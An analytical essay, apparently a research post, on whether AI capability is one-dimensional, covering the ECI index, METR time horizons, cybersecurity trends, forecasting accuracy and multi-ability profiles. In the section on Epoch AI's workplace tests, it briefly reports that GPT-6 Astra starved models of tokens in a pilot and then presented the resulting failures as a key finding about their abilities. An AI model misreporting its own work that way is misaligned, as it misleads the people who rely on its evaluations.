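| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that a second dimension appeared with reasoning models, separating models good at long searches for a solution from those good at broad recall. He calls the evidence suggestive.

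It is weaker than that, because the last row has only four models. After subtracting each test's average, four models can differ in only three independent ways, so the first component must account for at least a third of the variation, whatever the scores. A rough calculation puts its average share at about 60% for four unrelated tests, so a share of 64% is close to what one would expect by chance.

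Krakauer's appendix supports the same conclusion. He shuffled the scores on each test among the models 10,000 times, which removes any real relationship between tests. With seven models, the first component still explained 64% or more of the variance in about one shuffle in twenty. With four models, such a high share would be much more common. Krakauer writes that parallel analysis cannot be applied to the last period. In the seven analyses where he did apply it, it never supported keeping a second component.

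The second component's published eigenvalue for the last period, 1.88, also seems to be wrong. The eigenvalues for four tests must add up to 4, and a first component with 64% of the variation has an eigenvalue of 2.56, which leaves at most 1.44. The published value is probably a third too large because of how the calculation scaled the scores. Corrected, it would be about 1.41. That is still above 1, the threshold in Kaiser's rule, but with only four models an eigenvalue above 1 could easily occur by chance.

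None of this shows that the general factor stayed strong. Four models cannot tell us either way.

Even a reliable fall in the correlations could have come from the tests. When it released o1, OpenAI said that leading models did so well on MATH and GSM8K that neither test could tell them apart any longer, and these are two of Krakauer's four. Suppose one ability affects four tests equally and spreads models' scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. Luck and quirks particular to each test add a further standard deviation of 2 points. The correlation between any two tests is then

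$$\frac{10^2}{10^2+2^2}=0.96$$

and the first component accounts for 97% of the variation. If all the models then approach the maximum score, the same ability might spread their scores by only 2 points. With the quirks unchanged, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the first component's share to 62.5%. The number of abilities has not changed.

The fall from 92% to 80% is based on more models, and adding a fifth test, GPQA Diamond, gives a similar fall, from 92% to 77%. But reasoning models cannot have caused the fall, because it happened before o1-preview came out. Krakauer attributes it to developers starting to specialise, although with seven or eight models per period, chance could also explain part of it.

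Zhu's much larger data set from July 2026 is better evidence about the period since reasoning models arrived. Its first component still accounted for 79% of the variation, so the data show no sign of a collapse, but Zhu included no tests with images.

### Have the newer gains come from transfer?

The models of 2026 improved at more than mathematics. GPT-6 Astra solved every task on a cybersecurity benchmark and nearly mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI found that the Claude models were relatively strong in software engineering and relatively weak in mathematics, the opposite of what a developer would get by improving only mathematics.

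It is much harder to say how those gains came about. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the policy researcher Helen Toner asked where beyond mathematics and coding computers could grade answers to hard problems, and how far progress on such problems would spill over into other tasks. Broad progress could come from wider grading or from spillover. If developers built graders for many more kinds of work, models would improve widely even with no spillover.

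Developers have built more graders. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a way to automatically create training tasks for models that operate a computer. Each task comes with a program that inspects the computer's state and must return 0 at the start and 1 once the work is done. A checker can meet both conditions and still reward the wrong thing, so a second stage tests the checkers. Automated grading also suits cybersecurity, because a program can check whether an attack has worked. *Aligning Autoresearch* applies it even to writing, by training a reward that recognises expert writing.

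One result suggests that spillover from reasoning training has limits. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that progress sped up with reasoning models on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML. WeirdML's machine-learning tasks also involve programming, but they allow a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. If reasoning training improved everything equally, progress on WeirdML should have sped up too. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

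The experiments on small models suggest that some transfer is likely, but developers certainly also train models on particular fields, because they spend money on material for them. To measure how much each contributes, a developer would have to train two copies of a leading model, one of them without a field such as cybersecurity, and publish both sets of scores.

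## Do different domains improve at different speeds?

AI improves much faster in some domains than in others. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the length of task that the best systems could handle doubled about every three months in competition mathematics and about every twenty months in self-driving. These differences are consistent with a single capability dimension as long as the ratio between the speeds stays the same. A lasting change in the ratio would be evidence of a second dimension. The data contain a few possible changes of this kind, but most have simpler explanations.

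### The constant-ratio test

In the formula behind the ECI, a model's log-odds of success on benchmark $b$ are $\alpha_b(C-D_b)$. If capability rises by $\Delta C$ over some period, the log-odds rise by $\alpha_b\,\Delta C$. The ratio between the gains on two benchmarks is therefore

$$\frac{\alpha_1\,\Delta C}{\alpha_2\,\Delta C}=\frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_2}$$

The growth in capability cancels out, leaving only the two slopes, which are fixed properties of the tests. Progress can speed up or slow down, but only in the same proportion on both benchmarks.

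The same reasoning applies to time horizons. METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take human professionals. If the difficulty of a domain's tasks for AI rises by the same amount with each doubling of their length, then each doubling of the horizon in that domain requires a fixed number of ECI points. The highest ECI has recently risen by about 14 points a year. At that pace, a doubling time of four months corresponds to about 4.7 points per doubling, and a doubling time of eight months to about 9.3.

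The table shows two invented cases in which models start with a one-hour horizon in both domains. In the first, the horizon doubles every four months in domain A and every eight months in domain B. In the second, it doubles every eight months in both domains until month 16, when it starts doubling every four months in A.

| Month | Case 1, domain A | Case 1, domain B | Case 2, domain A | Case 2, domain B |
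| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 8 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 16 | 16 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 8 hours |

One dimension fits Case 1 perfectly, even though that case ends with the larger gap. It cannot fit Case 2, where the final gap is only two to one, because a doubling in A at first takes as much extra capability as a doubling in B but later takes half as much. The size of a gap is therefore very weak evidence about whether one dimension is enough. Testing whether the ratio of capability needed per doubling stays constant requires at least three measurements over time.

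The tests can also change the ratio. If 5% of a benchmark's questions have wrong answer keys, even a perfect model will score about 95%, and progress will seem to stop there while other domains keep improving. Replacing the tasks can change the measured rate too. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. Comparing the old figure for one domain with the new figure for another would introduce an error of about a fifth.

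### Time horizons in nine benchmarks

METR's original time horizons came only from software and research tasks. For its comparison of domains in July 2025, it used existing scores on nine benchmarks and estimated how long people would take on each task. It then fitted a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $h$ is the model's time horizon, $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, and $\beta$ measures how strongly task length affects success. At METR's typical $\beta$ of 0.6, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. For multiple-choice tests, METR added an allowance for guessing.

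| Domain | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions, competition mathematics and programming | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| METR's own software and research tasks | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Measured differently | About 20 months |

Models were far behind at computer use, but they were not improving at it more slowly. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, and at four months per doubling that is a lag of nearly two years, which matches METR's estimate. One dimension can explain this pattern if computer use is harder for models. Part of the difficulty may have come from clumsy tools. The paper introducing OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. The tasks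 themselves were simple. An Epoch AI essay on time horizons noted that people typically needed under two minutes for an OSWorld task and succeeded about 73% of the time, while the best AI systems at the time succeeded a little over 40% of the time.

The similar speed is less certain than the lag. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it could not estimate $\beta$ and assumed the usual 0.6. If all the tasks were equally long and a new model raised the score from 20% to 40%, the horizon would have doubled 1.6 times with a $\beta$ of 0.6, but only 0.8 times with a $\beta$ of 1.2, which is half the speed. METR also had more detailed results for LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The true $\beta$ for LiveCodeBench was much higher than 0.6, so the approximate method made progress look too fast.

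Self-driving has the most striking doubling time, but it is irrelevant to the single-dimension claim, which is about one model's scores on different tests. Tesla's driving software and a language model that does mathematics are separate systems built by different companies, so their capabilities need not rise together.

Time horizons make little sense in some domains. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give it a time horizon of over 1,000 minutes, but only because questions about longer videos aren't much harder. METR found no exponential trend that was clearly slowing in any domain, though it warned that people may build benchmarks mainly where they expect progress.

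### Equal steps in time are not equal steps in difficulty

The constant-ratio test works for time horizons only if each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using item response theory and a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

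This means a lagging domain can catch up suddenly even if capability has only one dimension. In 2025 the horizon for computer use was around two minutes, at the start of the easy stretch. If computer-use tasks follow the same curve, a small gain in capability could have taken models through nearly four doublings, up to 30 minutes, while models needed much larger gains for each doubling on software tasks. The ratio of speeds would then have changed a great deal. Fithian studied software tasks, so the curve for computer use could be different.

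The easy stretch may also have contributed to the apparent acceleration in software during 2024. It cannot explain the rapid progress since then, because the best model already had a horizon of 59 minutes by March 2025.

Even within software, the time a task takes humans is only a rough guide to its difficulty for AI. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

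### METR's update of November 2026

By May 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. On 20 November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with new results from a set of much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

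Those figures agree with the older ones. Going from 59 minutes to a 40-hour week takes 5.3 doublings, and 18 months passed between METR's March 2025 paper and Astra's release, which gives about 3.4 months per doubling.

Such long tasks are difficult to measure because someone has to establish how long people take to do them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, although the best models of 2025 had horizons in that range. With 14 tasks, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of 13 percentage points. At a $\beta$ of 0.6, that error alone could nearly double or halve a horizon, though METR's fit also uses shorter and longer tasks. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

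Errors in the human completion times affect the estimated horizons much more than the doubling time. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Counting failed human attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3. One possible bias in the doubling time remains untested. If METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, it would underestimate how long those tasks take, and the horizon would be growing faster than METR reports.

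METR also added tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But models had improved at designing evaluations. A year earlier, every model was "clearly below the bar", and Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

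Faisal concludes that AI is improving "far slower" on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. The results support the claim that AI is less capable on these tasks, but not that it is improving more slowly. METR has few such tasks, and verbal ratings don't measure how far apart the steps are. Moving from clearly below a bar to slightly above it in a year could be slow or very fast progress. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

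### Work inside the laboratories

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's coding agents speed up research and shows a similar contrast in their performance. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. They completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. One dimension can explain all three figures if inference coding is harder for AI. To find a second dimension, OpenAI would have to measure the same tasks again with later models.

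Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons for real work are much shorter than benchmark horizons and grow more slowly. Using company data, he calculates that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He calculates that the ECI and METR's chart together would imply roughly nine hours and six hours, respectively, for the same models.

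Part of that gap could come from tasks that no model could complete, for example because the request leaves out essential information. If 15% of real tasks are impossible, a model must succeed on 94% of the rest to succeed on 80% overall. With a $\beta$ of 0.6, its 80% horizon would be about a fifth as long as it would be without the impossible tasks. This would explain some of a thirtyfold gap, but far from all of it.

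Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. A constant share of impossible tasks would not explain this, because it shortens every model's horizon by the same factor. If the slower growth continued, it would still be compatible with one dimension if the ratio of the two speeds stayed the same, but four months is too short to tell. The tasks may also have changed, since employees probably give harder work to more capable agents.

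### Cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures time horizons on a separate set of cybersecurity tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had horizons well above both trends.

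Whether cybersecurity has sped up relative to software depends on the period used for the software figure. METR's software doubling time was seven months for 2019 to 2025 and about four months from 2024.

| Comparison | Earlier cyber estimate ÷ software | Later cyber estimate ÷ software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software speeds up from 7 to 4 months | 8 ÷ 7 = 1.1 | 4.7 ÷ 4 = 1.2 |
| Software stays at 4 months | 8 ÷ 4 = 2.0 | 4.7 ÷ 4 = 1.2 |

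In the first row, the ratio barely changes, so one dimension is enough. In the second row, it falls by two-fifths, which one dimension cannot explain. Neither comparison is fair, because METR's seven-month figure goes back to 2019 and much of the change in AISI's estimate may come from adding a few new models to a short series. A proper test would give the same models both sets of tasks and compare the horizons over two separate periods.

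Results for the two newest models in AISI's series also don't show whether cyber and software capabilities are improving at different speeds. METR added its warning about time horizons above 16 hours on the day it added an early version of Mythos Preview, so software measurements became unreliable just as cyber scores rose above their trend. Models may have sped up equally in both domains.

AISI found rapid improvement in all the other areas it tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. None of the domains stalled, as one might have if its abilities were entirely separate from those in other domains and developers had stopped investing in it.

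### Are the gaps closing?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader profile by dividing human cognition into ten abilities, based on a classification that psychologists developed from human test scores. A model can earn up to ten points for each, and a total of 100 would match a well-educated adult. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
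| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

The total score more than doubled, but the profile didn't become more even. The standard deviation of the ten scores rose from 2.7 to 3.1. Some gaps narrowed, such as the one between knowledge and reasoning, which fell from eight points to two, but knowledge was already near the maximum score. GPT-5 also has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, so any later progress in vision will narrow its gaps with those domains, even if mathematical ability continues to improve faster.

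The table cannot rule out a single capability dimension, because GPT-5 scored at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability. One rise in capability could produce all ten changes if the abilities improve with it at different enough rates. The unchanged scores are hardest to explain this way, especially those for speed and memory retrieval, which were neither at the bottom nor at the top of the scale. A third model would make the test much stronger. If speed suddenly improved while reasoning improved more slowly than before, the pattern would be hard to explain without a second dimension.

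The size of a gap depends on how the ability is defined, as in the case of long-term memory. The newest models can improve at an unfamiliar board game by practising and keeping notes. Hendrycks and colleagues treat external aids such as notes as workarounds for missing memory, so this progress would not necessarily raise the score for storing memories.

Vision is clearly less far behind than it was. The best clock-reading score rose from 13.3% in September 2025 to 66.7% a year later, a gain of 2.6 in log-odds. If the leading models' ECI rose by the usual 14 points over that year, the test's slope is about 0.18 log-odds per ECI point, between WeirdML's 0.08 and ARC-AGI's 0.21. One dimension can therefore explain this improvement, although two scores are too few to show whether progress accelerated. The November 2026 scores for language models that control a humanoid robot show how well the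 models perform, but not yet how fast they are improving.

Steady progress can also appear as a sudden jump in a score. On the games of ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's models went from 0.43% to 7.78% between spring and July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September with the standard harness. Each jump is a gain of 3.0 in log-odds, although the second is much larger in percentage points. If the runs are comparable, the models had been improving rapidly all along, but the gains became noticeable only once scores moved away from zero. The burst of solved mathematics problems in 2026 may partly have the same cause, since models solve almost none of a very hard set of problems until their ability approaches its difficulty.

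WeirdML is a better candidate for a real change in the ratio of improvement rates. Epoch AI found no acceleration on it when reasoning models arrived, although progress on the programming and mathematics measures did speed up. If capability had only one dimension, progress on WeirdML would have accelerated by the same proportion. But the early WeirdML scores cover too short a period to rule out such an acceleration.

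The shrinking deficit in the Claude models' mathematics scores may be another example. If the earlier deficit was real, mathematics improved faster relative to Claude's other abilities than it had before, and one number per model cannot reproduce that. The change is only a few ECI points.

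## Can a single number still forecast AI progress?

A single capability number can still forecast average benchmark scores, and the length of software task that models can handle, about a year ahead. It is much less useful for predicting whether a model can do a particular job. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave the top two models on its index work from its own office. Their index scores were nearly equal, but one did 17 percentage points better on that work. This also matters for policy because OpenAI has proposed that companies pace their development by limits based partly on one number.

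### Two steps that can go wrong

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways to predict how well AI agents would do on a benchmark. Some predicted a model's score directly from its release date or computing power. Others first predicted a general measure of capability, then used that to predict the benchmark score. Forecasts based on a single capability number use this two-step method, so they can fail if the general measure grows faster or slower than expected, or if its relationship with the benchmark changes.

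Ho and colleagues tested the second step on METR's time horizons. They randomly chose about 60% of the models that had a time horizon and fitted a straight line relating their combined capability score to the logarithm of the horizon. They then used the line to predict the horizons of the remaining models. For comparison, they did the same with single benchmarks in place of the combined score.

| Predictor of the time horizon | R² |
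| --- | --- |
| Combined capability score | 0.85 |
| FrontierMath | 0.97 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.75 |
| Median of 18 single benchmarks | 0.62 |
| SWE-bench Verified, LiveBench | Below zero |

A negative R² means that the predictions were worse than predicting the average horizon for every model. That is surprising for SWE-bench Verified, because both its tasks and METR's involve software. Six benchmarks beat the combined score, but none had more than 13 models, about half as many as the combined score, and a high R² is easy to get with so few. Small numbers also make the 0.85 uncertain, since the hidden group must have contained only about ten models. The combined score's main advantage is that it can use nearly every model, whereas more than half of the 38 benchmarks shared fewer than five models with METR's data, too few to attempt a prediction.

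The combined score also reproduces benchmark results fairly well, with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These figures measure fit rather than prediction, because the combined score was calculated from the same results. Zhu's test, which hid some scores from the calculation, gave an R² of 0.77 for a plain average and 0.81 for three factors.

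Hiding models at random is easier than forecasting, because most of the hidden models came out between models that the line had already used. A harder test is backtesting, in which the forecaster uses only older models to predict newer ones. Enough time has passed since Ho and colleagues published their line to try something similar. Their formula for the horizon $h$, in minutes, is

$$h=e^{3.69\,C-4.58}$$

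where $C$ is capability on the paper's original scale. One unit of $C$ is about 24 ECI points, so the horizon should double with every 4.5 points. The paper also estimated that the best score was rising by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 ECI points. In October 2025 the best score was 150, for GPT-5 Pro. The table compares what these figures imply for September 2026 with the results for GPT-6 Astra, which came out that month.

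| Forecast for September 2026 | Predicted | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best ECI, from the trend | 162 | 166 |
| Time horizon, from the actual ECI | 36 hours | About 40 hours |
| Time horizon, from the predicted ECI | 20 hours | About 40 hours |

The relationship between the index and the time horizon held up well, even though the horizon had grown about 18-fold since GPT-5. Most of the error came from the first step, because models improved faster than the trend. The full two-step forecast was too low by one doubling, or about four months of progress.

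The close agreement in the second row is partly luck. The actual horizon is a rough figure from a new set of tasks, and most of the human completion times are estimates. Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Astra's ECI as 169 in a late-October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, and that score would imply a horizon of 57 hours. The forecast in the first row is sensitive to its starting point. It would have been nearly 3 points higher if it had started from Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154 in November 2025.

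Forecasts for one benchmark are riskier. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026. Their general measure was a rating based on people's votes between models' answers. Epoch AI's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, is 77%, and the best score by late 2026 was still only 83%. The forecast was too high even though general progress was faster than expected. Scores seem to be levelling off below 100%, perhaps because some tasks are faulty, and a forecaster who knew only the general measure could not have predicted that.

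Uncertainty also grows quickly as forecasts extend further into the future. Ho and colleagues' method gave a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

### When the trend itself speeds up

A straight-line forecast of the ECI fails if its growth rate changes, and the rate has changed at least once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning. The best score rose from 127 then to 154 in November 2025. At the earlier pace it would have reached only about 141, which OpenAI's o1 had already passed in December 2024. A forecast that extended the old trend would have been about a year behind after 19 months.

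A second bend may have come in late 2025. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They measured progress on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

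That range makes a large difference to a forecast. If the old pace was 10 points a year, the new pace would add 19 points next year, but the interval allows anything from 15 to 28.

With models from all developers included, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR guessed that AI caused most of the recent speed-up, perhaps 80%, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found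 most informative, saying it could help competitors.

Any claim about speed also assumes that the points on the scale are equal in size. Suppose a company's best score rises from 130 to 140 in one year and to 159 in the next. Progress appears to have become 1.9 times faster. Now suppose a second scale counts each point above 140 as half a point. It ranks every model in the same order, but the two gains are now 10 and 9.5, so progress no longer appears to have sped up. A straight line drawn through the scores on the second scale would also reach a given level of capability on a different date.

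The ECI's formula sets its units by assuming an S-shaped curve of a particular form for every benchmark. Each doubling of the time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, has required about the same number of ECI points, which gives the units some further support. But doublings of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks.

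### Equal scores, unequal work

Epoch AI has tested the index against a use that matters to employers by giving models some of its own staff's work. Two rounds of the test took place in the autumn of 2026. In October, according to Mantell and Stewart, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas:

- graphic design
- short research reports
- interactive data tools
- research on AI data centres
- research design

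In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave each AI model about the same information as a new employee, along with its own workspace and a Google account. The model had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Graders then checked the result against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Their index scores at the time were 166 and 169.

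The models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

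In November Epoch AI ran its tests again on six models, including the newly released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Hong reports that none of the six met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to notice what needed fixing.

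If one number determined performance on this work, two models with nearly equal scores should have done about equally well. In the formula behind the ECI, the difference between 65% and 82% equals 4 index points if the work has ARC-AGI's slope and 11 if it has WeirdML's. At 14 points a year, that is four to ten months of progress, more than most of the specialisations seen in benchmark scores.

The sample is small, so chance could account for part of the gap. If there were 11 tasks, as in October, a 17-point gap would exceed two standard errors only if the difference between the models had a standard deviation across tasks of less than about 28 points. All the tasks also came from a single research organisation. On the 206 professional tasks of GDPx, Kan and colleagues found the opposite order, with GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Fable 5.2, though chance could also explain that margin. Replacing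 the ECI with a single score for "real work" would not fix the problem, because that score would also depend on whose work was tested.

A higher index score may also make little difference to a user whose tasks a model can already do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that for most purposes Fable 5.2 would not be noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI had scored Opus at 169 in October and scored Fable at 174 in November, although it changed how it calculated the scores in between.

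### What one weak skill does to a job

A job often requires several skills at once, and the weakest can decide whether the job gets done. Suppose a job has three steps that each require a different skill, and the whole job fails if any step fails. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of finishing the job is the product of the three success rates:

$$P=p_1\,p_2\,p_3$$

The table compares two invented models, each with an average success rate of 80%. The last column shows what happens when a person who never fails takes over each model's weakest step.

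| Success rates on the three skills | Average | Whole job | Whole job with a person's help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80%, 80%, 80% | 80% | 51% | 64% |
| 100%, 100%, 40% | 80% | 40% | 100% |

An index that recorded only the average would rate the models equally, but the even one is better on its own. This doesn't depend much on assuming that its failures are independent. It would finish 80% of the jobs if its failures all fell on the same ones, and 40% if no two fell on the same job. The uneven model finishes 40% in either case.

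The average becomes even less informative when a job requires many skills. A model with a 98% success rate on each of 20 skills would finish 67% of jobs that require all 20. If its success rate on one skill were 50%, its average would fall only to 95.6%, but it would finish just 34% of those jobs.

The same arithmetic helps explain how Fable 5.2 could meet 82% of Epoch AI's requirements without producing work that met the standard. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model had an 82% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten about 14% of the time. With a 65% chance, it would do so about 1% of the time. Hong and colleagues note that meeting 65% of requirements does not mean models are 65% of the way to automating the work, since the requirements they meet may be the easy ones.

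Two essays from late 2025 discussed what this means for forecasts. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner argued that AI's abilities would probably stay very uneven as models improved, and that people planning for AI should expect this. If Toner is right, forecasting when the average model ability will pass the average human ability does little to predict when AI can take over whole jobs. In *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick focused on bottlenecks, the weak points that hold up a process even when AI does everything else very well. But a bottleneck can disappear suddenly. His example was slide presentations, which improved sharply once image generators could produce readable, accurate pictures.

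In the invented example, raising the uneven model's weak skill from 40% to 60% increases the share of jobs it finishes from 40% to 60%. The same 20-point gain in one of the even model's skills increases its share from 51% to 64%. The average rises equally in both cases. Practical usefulness can therefore jump, or hardly change for a long time, while the index climbs steadily.

One reply to the bottleneck argument is that developers will fill the gaps, since they gain most by improving the weakest skill. Epoch AI saw this happen with one of its own tasks, making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, so Epoch AI dropped it from the test and now partly automates it in daily work. ARC-AGI-3 and the obscure board game also went from weaknesses to strengths within months. But these tasks were easy to score, unlike tasks that require judgement, such as recognising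 a failed experiment.

People can also work around a gap with a tool or another person, which makes unevenness an advantage. With help on one step, the uneven model in the table finishes every job, while the even one still fails more than a third of the time because it can fail at any step. This workaround works best when the user knows where the weakness is. If someone has to check every step for errors, much of the benefit is lost, and models that rate their own work above better human work will not be much help in finding them.

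A forecaster can instead extend the trend of the skill that limits the job. Suppose a model's success rate on that skill is 40% and its log-odds rise by 1 a year. The rate would then be 64% after one year, 83% after two and 93% after three. If the other skills are already reliable, this is also the forecast for the job. This method also uses a single number, but one chosen for the job. It is hard to know in advance which skill will limit the job, particularly because another may become the limit once developers have fixed the first.

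### Profiles instead of one number

The simplest alternative to a single index is a separate index for each domain. Epoch AI's indices for mathematics and software engineering showed the difference between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, and Epoch AI has since added one for cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on the cybersecurity index. That score falls between GPT-5.4's 157 in March and GPT-5.5's 162 in April, so open-weight models were six to seven months behind. For someone worried about hackers, this is a more useful forecast than a gap in general capability would be. However, a domain index has less data behind it, and some of the cybersecurity scores are based on only a few tests.

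Estimating more abilities per model requires much more data. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. With one ability per model, plus a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, they had 255 quantities to estimate, or about five scores for each. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's approach, with four abilities per model and four loadings and a difficulty for each benchmark, would have to estimate 906 quantities from the same data, with about 1.5 scores for each. With 18 abilities per model, the 3,222 abilities alone would outnumber the scores.

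A method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") does use 18 scales. It avoids the shortage by using written rubrics, rather than the models' scores, to work out what the tests require. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) gives a rubric for each scale, covering abilities such as attention, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of natural science. A language model follows the rubrics to rate how much of each ability a question demands, from 0 upwards. A question about the dose of a medicine might rate high on medical knowledge, moderate on arithmetic and low on attention.

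The researchers then measure a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. This gives a profile to compare with the demands of a new task before trying the model on it. Zhou and colleagues also trained a program to predict from the demand ratings whether a model would answer a question correctly. It did better than programs that used the text of the question, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. A single index cannot make such predictions, because it does not distinguish between questions of equal difficulty.

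However, ADeLe needs a model's result on each question, not just its overall score, and developers rarely publish these individual results. Someone also has to rate every question, using scales based on people's ideas about what makes a question demanding. If a model has a weakness that no rubric describes, the ratings will miss it, whereas the ECI would at least record a low score on any test that exposed it.

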